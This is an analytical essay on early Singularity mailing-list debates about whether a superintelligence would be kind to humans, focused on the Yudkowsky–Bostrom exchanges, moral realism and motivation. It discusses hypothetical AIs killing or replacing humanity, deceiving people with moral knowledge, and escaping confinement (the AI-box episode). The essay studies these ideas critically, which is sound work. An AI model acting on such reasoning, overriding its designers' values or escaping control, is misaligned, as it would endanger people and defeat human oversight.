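# Would a superintelligence be kind to humans? The early Singularity movement's debates, and evolution as a moral guide

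## The mailing lists, the people and the question they argued about

Between about 1996 and 2004, members of two email lists, Extropians and SL4, argued over whether a superintelligence would treat humans well. They used the word for a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. Both lists came out of transhumanism, the movement to extend human abilities and lifespans through technology. No superintelligence existed, so nobody could settle the question by experiment, and people argued from what they knew best, whether philosophy, economics, programming or biology.

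They were waiting for the Singularity, a term that the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had popularised. In a 1993 essay he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. He chose the term because smooth, simple models fail at a singularity in mathematics or physics, and he thought forecasts would fail in the same way once something smarter than the forecasters was at work. The activists on the lists later settled on a plainer meaning. *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism* (Yudkowsky, 2002) defined the Singularity as the events that follow from the rise of greater-than-human intelligence in any form, whether a computer program or an enhanced human brain. In this debate, the word covered both the creation of such intelligence and the changes people expected to follow.

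The debaters also constantly used a term from biology, natural selection, the process by which variants that copy themselves more successfully become more common. Some expected it to continue among machines, and some took it as a guide to what is good.

### Two lists and an institute

The Extropians were a transhumanist movement of the 1990s. Max More and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and an Extropy Institute a few years later. They coined "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. The movement's principles included boundless expansion, self-transformation and spontaneous order, and its politics leaned libertarian. Its email list covered a wide range of subjects, including the Kosovo war, food supplements and the future of intelligence.

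Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was nineteen in April 1999, wanted something more practical. In the announcement of a new Singularitarian list, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), he ruled out futuristic debate and confined the list to specific efforts and immediate choices. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Singularitarians policy*, added that the list had no lurkers or posters, "only Singularitarians", people who were trying to bring the Singularity about. (The announcement puts the launch on "Sunday, March 11th", and Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* repeats the date. But 11 March 1999 was a Thursday and 11 April a Sunday, and on 9 April Yudkowsky was still writing of the launch as something to come. April is almost certainly right.)

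SL4 followed in February 2000, as a place for the debate that the Singularitarian list excluded. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", from Yudkowsky's scale for grading people by how much future technology they could contemplate calmly. Yudkowsky explained in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* (October 2000) that a person at level two should be able to think about galactic exploration "without turning a hair". He conceded that nearly everyone had started to use the levels for what fascinated them instead. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described SL4 as a "topic focus" list and not a "free speech" one, with moderators and a preference for advanced topics. The quality of posts still varied. In March 2000, a member forwarded a newspaper report that the computer scientist Bill Joy feared something like human extinction. In response, Greg A (2000), in *Re: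 [SL4] washington post article*, recommended his own company's technology and offered a voicemail service as a working example of automation that would preserve human traits.

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), which Yudkowsky released on 1 January 2000, proposed an organisation to build superintelligence. He founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with Sabine Atkins and Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur he had met on the Extropians list. Its declared mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for an AI deliberately designed to have and keep goals that are good for humans, and his *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) set out how one might design it.

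The institute was tiny. In its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, Emerson (2004) listed $7,000 as the largest gift of March and April 2004 and asked donors to match $10,000 towards a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky. The team meant to program the world's first general AI had two confirmed members. Emerson also wrote that the institute would not start any project that could threaten human existence without proof that the net result would be good for all of humanity. The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2013.

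The nearest thing this group had to a manifesto was *The Singularitarian Principles*, a long web document by Yudkowsky (2000), revised in April 2001. It defined a Singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable and who works to that end. Yudkowsky made four principles part of the definition and offered five more as a description of what most Singularitarians believed. He claimed no authority over other Singularitarians and said that someone could reject most of the principles and still be one. But he was strict about the principle he called Globalism, which ruled out wanting a private Singularity. It excluded anyone who hoped to be the first to copy her mind into a computer and leave everyone else behind, though someone who expected the Singularity to exterminate all of humanity, including herself, could still qualify.

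### The people

- Yudkowsky pressed hardest for building superintelligence as fast as possible. He began by trusting that great intelligence would bring great morality, and abandoned that faith between about 2000 and 2003.
- Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, treated the Singularity as one scenario among several and thought that humans could make some sense of superhuman minds. He also had a "singleton thesis", on which the world ends up under a singleton, a single agent or decision-making body with no serious rival.
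- Robin Hanson, an economist, then at Berkeley, doubted explosive growth and thought that economics and the theory of selection would still apply to posthumans (the successors of present-day humans).
- Max More found human-level AI fairly plausible and superintelligence much more remote. He also doubted that everything would change within days or weeks of its arrival.
- Hans Moravec, a roboticist, sketched a future in which old-style humans keep the Earth and "hardball competition" rules everywhere else.
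- Ben Goertzel, chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, belonged to the pro-Singularity group and praised *Creating Friendly AI* as the most intelligent writing on AI he had read in many years.
- Eugene Leitl warned that the times might become "too interesting for monkeys to survive", the monkeys being us. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Singularity?*, answered that it would all be over before anyone had time to panic.
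- den Otter stood for looking after oneself: become posthuman early, because that is the best insurance. This description comes from Yudkowsky, who opposed him.
- Brent Allsop and J. R. Molloy argued as ordinary members of the Extropians list.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1996 | Yudkowsky writes the first version of *Staring into the Singularity* |
| Early 1998 | Bostrom and David Pearce found the World Transhumanist Association |
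| September 1998 | The Extropians list debates Vinge's Singularity for two weeks |
| April 1999 | Yudkowsky opens the Singularitarian list |
| 1 January 2000 | Yudkowsky publishes *The Singularitarian Principles* and *The Plan to Singularity* |
| 6 February 2000 | A member sends the first message on SL4 |
| July 2000 | Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute |
| June 2001 | The institute releases version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI* |
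| March 2002 | Yudkowsky, playing a confined AI, persuades a volunteer gatekeeper to let it out |
| May 2004 | Yudkowsky writes *Collective Volition*, on what goals to give a Friendly AI |

### The 1998 argument over Vinge

The best record of how these people argued comes from September 1998. Hanson thought talk about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. In *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, Hanson (1998) told the Extropians that he had invited 34 people to write up to 1,500 words each on Vinge's version of the idea. Thirteen accepted, including Bostrom, More and Yudkowsky. Vinge replied to each, and then anyone on the list could join in. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson left readers to judge how well the discussion had worked.

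Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of continued technical progress, and that once it existed, progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than any past advance. In his experience, critics usually objected to the idea of a machine as intelligent as a human. This group mostly didn't dispute this and instead attacked the claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

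That dispute matters for the question of kindness because if humans can know nothing about how a superintelligence would behave, neither optimists nor pessimists have grounds for their predictions. Hanson argued that a creature with human-level understanding could grasp higher levels at least in general terms, if slowly. He complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that kept bright people from thinking past a certain point, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who scolded anyone for trying. Vinge kept his intuition but conceded part of Hanson's point. He suggested that a superhuman might be rather like a person with extraordinarily good hunches and a vast amount of processing below awareness. He also thought that if the change came gradually, speculating about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death".

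In the posts that Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) exchanged on the list, the programmer Hal Finney made the most careful contribution. People often said that posthumans would be to us as we are to insects, so we had no hope of understanding them. Finney replied that insects cope with humans without understanding them. A butterfly's instincts amount to a working model of its surroundings that covers humans well enough, because it avoids large animals. Lice, fleas, ants and roaches thrive alongside us. Humans might likewise predict a few simple things about posthumans without following their thoughts, and Finney suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution might offer one such prediction.

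This is a good answer to the claim that we can know nothing, but it is less comforting than it looks. Insects got their models of large animals through natural selection over a very long time, as the ones with bad models died. Humanity would have gone through no such selection before meeting its first superintelligence. The lice and roaches also thrive despite what humans want for them.

List members also argued about how fast machine intelligence would advance. In a simple model Yudkowsky had offered earlier, computers as clever as human engineers take two years to double the speed of computers. Because the engineers are themselves computers, they then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or four years, at the end of which computing power is infinite. Hanson challenged the assumption that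 progress speeds up in proportion to the thinking applied to it. He pointed out that the human population had tripled since 1930, but the doubling time of computer hardware had not tracked that growth. He added that no one would expect doubling the number of hardware researchers next year to halve the doubling time.

Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the model as an illustration of positive feedback, and that his real case rested on nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought. His actual reason for confidence was that he believed he could create a transhuman intelligence within five years, given a computer as powerful as a brain and an effort the size of the Manhattan Project. "Because I, personally, think I can do it," he wrote. This was a statement of self-belief, and it didn't answer the rough data Hanson had offered. But Hanson's objection applies only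 to that one model of growth, and doesn't show that machines able to redesign themselves would progress at a human pace.

Hanson gave up on his tidy format after ten days. He concluded that Vinge seemed to use "singularity" to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Yudkowsky posted a parody in the style of the King James Bible, in which the Singularity appears to each man "after the profession of he who saw it", as economics to the economist and as control over matter to the nanotechnologist. Mitchell Porter announced that he had settled the outstanding questions by flipping a coin. He reported that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible and would not raise humans to its level, but that whether it would leave them alone "remains uncertain".

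### What the archives can show

Email archives of this kind preserve the views of people who liked to argue in public. Hanson's site has fifteen selected posts from the fortnight, and five people wrote twelve of them. Twenty-one of the 34 people he invited, including Moravec and Leitl, contributed no comment. The lists were also selective, since the Singularitarian list accepted only committed people and SL4 had moderators. Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 that people who shared den Otter's outlook tended to end up on the margins of the Singularity groups because they professed no interest in acting together. He also told the sociologist James Hughes that he could think of only two cases in which anyone had agreed with that outlook, but this was an interested party's impression rather than a count. The archives are good evidence of who made which argument, when they made it and what reply they got.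 They don't show how common any view was among the silent subscribers, let alone among AI researchers or the public.

### Three questions in one

Very little of the 1998 selection concerns kindness directly. When the lists did take it up, people often talked past each other, because "would a superintelligence be kind to humans?" bundles together three questions:

- Would a superintelligence know what is good?
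- Would it act on that knowledge?
- Does what is good include human survival?

Anyone who expects a superintelligence to spare humanity out of goodness alone needs a yes to all three questions. The revised *Singularitarian Principles* shows that a yes to one does not guarantee a yes to the others. Yudkowsky recalled that he had once been sure that "superintelligent" meant "super-ethical", and he still marked this as probably true, but he marked as unknown whether such ethics would look anything like kindness and love. He allowed that superintelligences might break humans up for spare atoms and be right to do so. He even argued that a Singularity certain to kill everyone might be a goal for all of humanity to share, since dying in the creation of something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age.

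A sceptic can reject any step in the argument that a superintelligence would be kind to humans. There may be no moral truth for it to discover. It may know what is good and not care, as a swindler may know that fraud is wrong. Or the good, correctly understood, may give humans no special importance. People can test whether a given machine acts on what it knows to be good, but observing machines can't settle whether human survival is part of the good, because that is a question of ethics.

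Humans might also survive even if superintelligences weren't kind to them. The physicist Michael Nielsen, one of the thirteen commentators, pointed to bacteria, which humans have never managed to dominate. Vinge liked the comparison and added that superintelligences might want to live somewhere else, such as the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. But he warned that second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck on Earth with us.

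## The argument that a superintelligence would discover what is right and do it

In the late 1990s Yudkowsky thought that nobody needed to arrange for a superintelligence to behave well. It would work out what is right and then do it, and humans could help most by keeping their own opinions out of its way. His messages and web pages from 1998 and 1999 support an argument in four steps:

1. There is a correct answer to the question of what to do, and it doesn't depend on what anyone thinks or wants.
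2. A sufficiently intelligent mind finds that answer.
3. A mind that finds the answer acts on it.
4. So humans should build a mind that can look for the answer, and should not impose their own guesses on it.

Step 1 is a form of moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. Steps 1 to 3 together imply moral convergence, the claim that sufficiently intelligent minds end up with the same, correct moral goals.

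None of the argument's steps mentions human survival, and Yudkowsky didn't think it was guaranteed. In *Dreams of Transcendence* (1999), he wrote that he wanted to serve the ultimate good and hoped it would turn out to include endless growth for every human being.

The conclusion also needs a premise that isn't on the list, namely that starting values would damage a superintelligence's search for the right answer. Yudkowsky was convinced that they would. Without this premise, his advice doesn't make sense, because giving decent starting values to a superintelligence that will find the right answer anyway looks harmless.

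### Why Yudkowsky trusted logic more than values

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, a web page that grew out of Hanson's discussion of Vinge, compared rational goals, which an AI has for reasons, with arbitrary goals, which somebody has just given it. If an AI with both kinds keeps redesigning itself and loses a rational goal, it can work the goal out again from the reasons, but it cannot recover a lost arbitrary goal. He treated moral questions as questions of truth, and wrote, "Truths are more stable under superintelligence than lies." He gave an 85% chance that there is some point beyond which rational goals are certain to prevail, at least in AIs that humans could design. Even if there is no such point, he thought they were nearly certain to prevail.

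Yudkowsky's evidence was that clever people have long put their own goals ahead of the ones evolution gave them. This is weak evidence, because someone who gives up having children for the sake of mathematics already loves mathematics. She is following one motive over another rather than acting on pure logic. Yudkowsky also assumed that there is a fact behind some final goal which an AI could rediscover, just as it could rediscover that 17 is prime if it forgot. Moral realists and their opponents disagree about whether any final goal has such a fact behind it.

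Yudkowsky did not claim to know the right answer. He thought our fate depended on whether superintelligences would need our atoms, whether they would value humans and, if they did, whether they would upgrade us by force. A superintelligence that needed our atoms and saw no value in us would kill us. One that valued us might turn us into posthumans whether we liked it or not, or might let us live in a simulated world until we grew up. One with no use for our atoms and no interest in us would probably still give us all the computing capacity we wanted, because doing so would encourage Singularities, or else it would leave us alone. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions and said the arguments changed every month.

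Yudkowsky (1998) proposed a practical rule for programmers in *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a half-finished design document. The rule appeared in a section called "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws", a reference to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots had three laws, the first of which forbids harming humans. An early wording of the directive was "Never allow arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals to enter the AI." The novelist Damien Broderick objected that no limited mortal can know in advance what another intelligence would regard as arbitrary. Yudkowsky replied that this was no reason to add all the "coercions" one wanted, his word for goals and rules that programmers force on an AI. He was right about that, but Broderick had found a real difficulty, because a programmer who keeps out arbitrary goals must still rely on a human guess about which goals are arbitrary.

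Michael Lorrey, another list member, suggested a single rule: the AI should choose whatever best serves its own long-term rational self-interest. He thought that if libertarian theory was correct, such an AI would also do the least harm to others. Yudkowsky called this "exactly wrong". He said there should be no basic rules at all, "not even to serve the truth", and the AI would have to guess, like a philosophically honest human. Lorrey protested that it must have at least one primary goal. Yudkowsky answered that the programmer didn't have to be the one to supply it.

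### The Interim Goal System

That left him needing to explain how a machine with no goals could ever do anything. His explanation was the Interim Goal System, a way for an AI to act sensibly before it knows which goals are really worth having. Yudkowsky described it to Bostrom in February 1999 roughly as follows:

- The AI starts with a blank slate and considers two possibilities: either at least one goal has some value, or every goal has zero value.
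- If every goal has zero value, no choice is better than any other. That possibility therefore gives the AI no reason to prefer one action to another.
- So the AI can act as if some goal, call it G, has value. It doesn't have to believe this, and it doesn't yet know what G is.
- The AI's general knowledge then suggests what to do. For example, thinking about a goal usually helps to achieve it, so thinking about G is worth doing.

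The cancelling step is sound, and a little algebra shows why. Let *p* be the probability that some goal has value, and let *V(a)* and *V(b)* be the worth of two actions if so. If no goal has value, both actions are worth zero. The difference between their expected values is then

*p* × *V(a)* + (1 − *p*) × 0 − [*p* × *V(b)* + (1 − *p*) × 0] = *p* × [*V(a)* − *V(b)*].

As long as *p*, the chance that anything matters, is above zero, its size doesn't change which action ranks higher. An action worth 10 beats an action worth 4 whether *p* is 99% or 1%.

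Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to people. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999), written for a general audience, he said that humanity's role was "to become or create our successors". He treated the meaning of life as the practical question of what an intelligent person should choose to do. He reasoned that if nobody knows the ultimate good, a sensible first step is to create a mind that can find out. After *Creating Friendly AI* appeared in 2001, he called the FAQ "a bit obsolete" but still sent newcomers to it.

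After the cancelling step, the algebra gives no way to find *V(a)* and *V(b)*. For any goal that an action serves, one can describe an opposite goal that the same action frustrates, and a mind with no idea which goal is the real one has no reason to take the action or avoid it. Yudkowsky conceded that the AI would need some knowledge before it could make particular choices, and expected that knowledge to settle those choices. But the AI could know every fact about how to build hospitals and bombs without learning which to build.

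It is also unclear why a machine with no goals would do the calculation. Expected values affect a system's choices only if somebody has programmed it to pick the option with the highest one. The Interim Goal System therefore already has a goal, which is to choose whatever is most worth choosing. This means that in step 3 of the argument, Yudkowsky's AI would act on what it found to be right because he had designed it to, and its intelligence alone would not guarantee that it did.

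Yudkowsky preferred this design to fixed values because he feared that a conflict between two versions of the same goal could drive an AI insane. Suppose that programmers give an AI the starting goal "make humans happy". Once the AI can learn and reason about goals in general, it will form its own estimate of how much human happiness matters, which will almost certainly differ at least slightly from the original. The AI then has two versions of the goal with different priorities. Protecting the original requires more and more special code to stop the AI from changing it. With an interim goal, programmers instead explain to the AI what the goal is for and what happens if it fails.

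Yudkowsky applied this to safety in an unpublished part of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which he quoted on the list. He thought humans evolved a sense of honour and the maxim that the end doesn't justify the means because they had often made disastrous choices through ignorance. An AI wouldn't share those emotions, he argued, but it would still make mistakes and need precautions. He proposed giving it the precautions as knowledge, such as that a human should review any tampering with its goals.

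### Fabulich's objection

Yudkowsky's AI begins with two possibilities, that some goal has value or that every goal has zero value, and he treated these as covering every case. In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Dan Fabulich (March 1999) pointed out that a goal can also have value to one agent and to no one else. He wrote that his own goals were perfectly real but had value only to him.

If goals have value only relative to an agent, there are particular things that Fabulich should do, and they may conflict with what the AI should do. This possibility therefore matters to his decision, unlike the possibility that every goal is worthless, which implies nothing about what to do. His example was an AI that breaks him down for spare parts. The AI may value this outcome positively and Fabulich may value it negatively, and if value is relative to the agent, both are correct. He would then be right not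 to support building such an AI, however well it reasoned.

Yudkowsky replied the same morning that the old account of the Interim Goal System was out of date and that the system no longer depended on objective morality. He said the AI assumes only that one option in a choice is "most correct", and readers could add "to the AI" after those words if they preferred. He had also changed the Prime Directive, which now required programmers to "maintain choices as the holistic function of reasoning". This meant spreading goals through everything the AI knows, so that they would reassemble when the AI changed its own design.

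Yudkowsky's reply still allows a superintelligence to reach a moral answer, but it removes the reason for trusting that answer. People were supposed to leave moral decisions to a superintelligence because it would find the answer that is correct for everyone. If it finds only the answer that is most correct to itself, Fabulich has no more reason to accept the result than to accept a stranger's decision about how to spend his savings. Yudkowsky didn't address the spare-parts case, which was the point of the objection.

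### The exchange of December 1998

Fabulich disputed step 1. Bostrom had already disputed step 3 on the Extropians list, and his exchange there with Yudkowsky remains the clearest record of the disagreement.

The argument grew out of a question about when the Singularity should happen. Bostrom suggested that if it is morally better for people now alive to survive the Singularity, we should take that into account when deciding how hard to push for it. If a one-year delay would dramatically raise everyone's chances of survival, he was fairly sure that waiting would be right. Yudkowsky disagreed. He wrote that if this really was the moral thing to do, the same reasoning would bind the minds that came after the Singularity, so humans could rely on them. There would be a real problem if morality didn't bind those minds, but he saw no way to find out except by trying. His reply doesn't address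 Bostrom's example, because even a perfectly moral superintelligence couldn't delay its own arrival after the fact.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom also disagreed about how much ethics people already know. Yudkowsky doubted that people who knew the objective morality could still debate it rationally. Bostrom replied that he had often debated positions he thought he knew were correct, and that knowing something doesn't require complete certainty. Yudkowsky (1998) allowed that Bostrom might be right but preferred "to play it safe". Bostrom said everyone on the list knew, for example, that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. Yudkowsky said he didn't know that it was wrong, only that it was, "with at least 90% probability, not right".

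Bostrom then distinguished between recognising good and bad and being motivated to act on it, which Yudkowsky had treated as one thing. He was willing to agree that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise good and bad, but whether it would be motivated to act accordingly was "a different question". Very intelligent people are sometimes very wicked, and he saw no reason why wickedness should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. He concluded that we should build strong moral drives into superintelligences, and presumably tie them to a moral system that places great value on human survival.

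On 6 December Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He asked what would happen if the programmers got the values wrong, or if the values they built in conflicted with what the AI worked out for itself. He also challenged Bostrom to define "human". If the definition were too rigid, he argued, an AI devoted to human survival might keep people alive for unimaginable lengths of time, forbid them to copy their minds into computers or even to relieve their own boredom, and leave them screaming for ever, and he would prefer a quick death to that.

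The horror story rested on a claim that mistakes in the first version of an AI's goals will either cancel out or grow as it improves itself. Yudkowsky thought a mind that looks for correct answers tends to cancel them, while a mind that starts from imposed values could end up anywhere. He gave a 1% chance that imposed values could lead to paradise where the alternative was extermination. Even then, somebody would have to ban the enhancement of human intelligence or impose the same values on people, and imposing lasting values on people cut the odds by another factor of 100, to one in 10,000. He didn't explain where these figures came from. Bostrom had also written that, moral or not, we would want to make sure that superintelligences were kind to humans and let them copy their minds into computers. Yudkowsky answered that making sure of this would be immoral. He considered it as bad as torturing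 children to death, and far more certain to be evil.

Bostrom (1998) replied the next day that a superintelligence could work out what people mean by words like "good" and "right", and how they intend them to apply to particular cases. The remaining task was to define a moral system that valued our survival and our gradual change into posthumans, and then to give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. His answer to what happens if we get it wrong was "Then possibly we're fucked." But he thought the screaming immortals unlikely and proposed safeguards. For instance, the moral system could include a clause that let humans or their descendants overrule its other laws by democratic decision, instead of fixing for ever how to treat humans.

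Yudkowsky had compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could divert. Bostrom suggested getting into the driver's seat early, before the truck picked up speed. He refused to agree that securing human survival was immoral. Even if it were slightly immoral, he would still do it, because humans want to survive and it was too much to ask people to deliberately engineer their own martyrdom.

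Yudkowsky's worry about definitions was a good one, and Bostrom's answer only partly addresses it. A superintelligence may understand exactly what its designers meant by "human", but that helps only if it wants to do what they meant. If it wants to follow the words they wrote, it will understand their mistake and carry it out anyway. The democratic clause has the same weakness, since somebody has to define who gets a vote and what counts as a decision.

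But Yudkowsky's own plan was no safer in this respect. "We should program the AI to seek out *correct* answers," he wrote in December, and programmers can get that instruction wrong like any other. Three months earlier, he had told Lorrey not to give the AI even the goal of serving the truth, which is hard to distinguish from the goal of seeking correct answers.

The next day Bostrom replied to a member who thought that nobody could outsmart a vastly more intelligent prisoner. He wrote that the trick was to choose a superintelligence's values so that it wouldn't want to hurt us, because "if nobody wants to commit crimes, you don't need any police". On 11 December Bostrom (1998) wrote that he wasn't claiming that objective moral truths exist, only that if there are any, the wrongness of torturing people for fun is very probably one of them. So his plan, unlike Yudkowsky's, would still make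 sense if moral realism were false.

By February 1999 Bostrom and Yudkowsky had moved closer to agreement. Bostrom proposed giving superintelligences full freedom to think about morality and, once they were clever enough not to make stupid mistakes, full control over their own motives, provided that they started with respect for human rights as their default value. He reasoned that if there was an objective morality, they would discover it and change the default. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be happy with this as an outcome of the debate, but "a lot happier" if the programmers reached the same result through what the AI knew. Neither said much about a problem with the proposal. An AI that values only human rights has no obvious reason to replace that value with an objective morality it discovers. It would do so only if its designers had also given it a desire to follow objective morality.

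### Sparing humans as moral insurance

Bostrom's other argument of 7 December was meant to hold even if one accepted Yudkowsky's premises. He wrote that the universe has enough resources to be generous to a few humans, including those who use resources inefficiently because they refuse to upload. Sparing them would be a wise "moral insurance policy", he argued. If human life turned out to have great moral value after we had let a selfish superintelligence destroy it, the outcome would be hundreds of times worse than what Hitler did.

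He gave no formula, but it is easy to write one. Let *p* be the probability that humans matter morally. Let *V* be the value lost if they matter and the superintelligence destroys them, and let *C* be the value it gives up by leaving them the resources they need. It should preserve humans when

*p* × *V* > *C*.

To use invented numbers, suppose that a superintelligence could produce a quadrillion units of value from everything within its reach, and that humans need one quadrillionth of this, so *C* is 1 unit. If *V* is 1,000 units and *p* is only 1%, destroying humans would lose an expected 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units, while keeping them would use 1 unit. With these values of *C* and *V*, humans are worth keeping whenever *p* is above 0.1%. But if *p* is 1% and the Earth stood in the way of a project worth 50 units, the superintelligence should destroy them.

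Fractions this tiny appeared in the debate itself. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Singularity Mind-Benders*, imagined superintelligences setting aside a quadrillionth of their computing power for mortals, and in *Singularity Analysis* he had considered a quintillionth. If so little is enough, even a very sceptical superintelligence should set it aside for humans, and it could do the same for a great many other creatures that might matter.

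The sum leaves out the possibility Yudkowsky feared, that preserving humans does harm. If we invent a 1% chance that it causes 1,000 units of harm, perhaps by trapping them in lives they can't end, the expected harm is another 10 units. That cancels the benefit and makes preserving humans a net loss. Bostrom could reasonably have replied that a superintelligence that has spared humans can change its policy when it learns more, while one that has destroyed them probably can't bring them back.

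A bigger problem for the insurance argument is that it depends on uncertainty. If step 2 is right, a superintelligence eventually knows whether humans matter, so *p* becomes either 0 or 1 and there is nothing to insure against. The argument is therefore strongest for the designers, who have to decide before anyone knows, and for an AI that is still working out the answer. It has no force for a machine that doesn't care about moral value, because such a machine loses nothing it wants when it destroys something valuable.

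### Whether moral judgement motivates by itself

Bostrom's distinction between recognising the good and being moved by it is an old one in philosophy. Internalists hold that someone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have at least some motivation not to do it. Externalists hold that the judgement is one thing and the motivation another, and that a person can have the first without the second. (This has nothing to do with Yudkowsky's "Externalism", which was his name for an Interim Goal System for humans.)

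The best evidence for internalism is how reliably moral judgment and motivation go together. If you persuade a friend that eating meat is wrong, you expect her to feel some reluctance the next time she sees a steak. If she cheerfully orders it while saying she agrees with you, you start to wonder whether she does. Internalists say she doesn't really hold the view and is only repeating the words.

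Externalists point to people who seem to make moral judgements without caring about them, such as the swindler who knows that fraud is wrong. Someone in a deep depression may also still believe that he ought to help his neighbour but feel no pull to do it. Externalists explain the friend's reluctance by a desire that most people already have, the desire to do what is right. David Hume's view of motivation supports them, since he held that a belief about how things are moves you to act only when combined with something you want. In response, many internalists have retreated to the weaker claim that moral judgements motivate people in so far as they are rational.

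Externalism clearly undermines the superintelligence argument. If it is true, people's desire to do right comes from their nature and upbringing, and a machine would have that desire only if somebody put it there or it happened to arise in training. Internalism helps the argument less than one might expect. Step 3 requires the moral motive to outweigh competing motives, but internalism guarantees only some moral motivation, and a person can feel a twinge of guilt and take the money anyway.

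Internalism can also be true without making any machine safer. If judging an act wrong requires being motivated to avoid it, then a machine without that motivation doesn't make moral judgements. But it could still predict exactly which acts people will call wrong and why, and use that knowledge to deceive them, even if an internalist wouldn't call it moral knowledge.

The version of internalism that would rescue step 3 holds that it is irrational to ignore what one knows to be right, and that a superintelligence must be rational in this sense. The second claim is harder to defend. To design weapons or run an economy, a machine needs to be good at predicting events and choosing how to achieve its goals, but it is not obvious that it needs anything more.

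Later writers on AI have mostly tried not to depend on the outcome of this dispute. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics 1*, for example, concerns the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It leaves aside the literature on moral realism because philosophers disagree and nobody can currently settle the matter by observation. Bostrom kept both halves of his 1998 position in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where he wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, but that its designers would have to specify its original motivations.

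### The superwisdom thesis

The old argument still has defenders. *The Superwisdom Thesis*, a 2025 essay, argues that telling better from worse is part of intelligence, and that recognising value and acting on it are not separate abilities. On this view, a mind that improves itself must recognise what is valuable, notice where it falls short, want to do better, and then invent the means. Such a mind couldn't keep a destructive goal, because the ability that lets it improve itself would also let it see that the goal was incoherent. The essay calls this kind of intelligence "superwisdom".

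The essay bases its case for objective value on patterns that are best at something. Hexagons divide a surface with the least wall, spheres hold the most volume for their surface, and dolphins and sharks evolved similar shapes because those shapes move well through water. The essay argues that any sufficiently clever mind would discover the same things. It extends this to ethics with a test of complexity, under which things have value if they create or sustain complex systems that work together, but not if they reduce such systems to something crude. Turning the Earth's living things into computing hardware would fail this test.

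The essay claims that hexagonal cells need 15% less material than square ones, but for cells of equal area the saving in wall length is about 7%. The argument has a larger problem that would remain even if every figure were right. A hexagon is best for the purpose of enclosing area with little wall, and a mind can know this without caring whether anyone stores honey. Similarly, an engineer can use an understanding of what makes a bridge efficient to build one or to destroy one.

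The essay's claim that intelligence includes wisdom by definition doesn't help either. By that definition, the essay calls a very capable machine with arbitrary goals "superhuman narrow optimization" rather than a superintelligence. But the name doesn't change what the machine could do, which is what people worry about.

It is also unclear whether superwisdom would save humans. In the essay, humans are valuable largely because they have the psychology to create minds greater than their own. Once those minds exist, humans are no longer needed for that purpose. And if complexity is what matters, a superintelligence might be able to replace humans with something more complex.

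A reply from 2026 starts from that last worry and applies even if the superintelligence is thoroughly moral. People usually justify putting humans above other animals by pointing to our intelligence, our art and the richness of our experience. A superintelligence might be able to create beings that exceed us in all these respects, suffer less and enjoy life more, and the same standard would put those beings above us. It might ignore our losses when creating them, just as people planning a hydroelectric dam ignore the losses of the squirrels in the valley. It wouldn't need to hate us to do this, and it might consider each year of delay in creating our successors a serious moral loss.

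One natural answer is that all beings above a certain level count equally, so no being counts for more than a human. But a superintelligence that accepted this might devote all its resources to creating as many beings as possible just above that level. It would also have to decide how to count minds that can merge and split again. A stronger answer is that harming people who exist is worse than failing to create people who don't. Most of us believe something like this, but it is a further moral claim, and the harm to existing people might not outweigh the value of an enormous number of very happy successors.

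This reply doesn't require the superintelligence to have found a deep moral truth. It could pick up such a view by generalising from what humans have written about ethics, and people might not notice for a long time. It would give answers that most people like to questions about hospital budgets or cruelty to puppies, and the difference would show only when it had to choose between us and something it thought better. The proposed remedy is to build systems with a specific commitment to the continuation of humanity, much as a state defends its own people without first proving that they are the most deserving. Bostrom proposed nearly the same thing in December 1998, and anyone who tries it will have to define "human", as Yudkowsky requested.

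## The arguments from gratitude, plenty and cooperation

In September 2000 a member of the Extropians list who posted as Zero Powers wrote that he could see why humans would want a friendly AI, but asked, "why would the AI want to be friendly to us?" He imagined himself as the AI and decided that he would probably find his makers unworthy of his time, resent them for trying to exploit him, and leave to explore the universe. The thread ran for most of the month, and several members proposed reasons for a superintelligence to treat us well.

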